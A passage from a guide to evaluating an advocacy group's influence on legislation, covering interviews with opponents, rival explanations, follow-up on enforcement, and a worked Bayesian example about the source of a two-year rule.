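5. Interview opponents. A trade association's lobbyist knows which arguments forced her to respond. She may also exaggerate the group's power to frighten her own members into paying, so compare her account with what she did at the time.
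6. List rival explanations, such as an incident, an election, another group or a minister who had already decided. Work out what each would predict, then look for evidence that separates them.
7. Return after the law takes effect to see whether the agency enforces it and companies behave differently.

The sixth step can use simple probability. Suppose the evaluator begins with a 20% chance that the advocate's draft was the source of the two-year rule. She finds the advocate's exact wording in an early committee draft. She thinks this match would be 60% likely if the advocate was the source and 10% likely otherwise, perhaps because the advocate and the committee had both copied an older law. The chance rises to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. If she then learns that the committee's lawyer had used the same sentence in a bill two years earlier, the chance should fall most of the way back to 20%.
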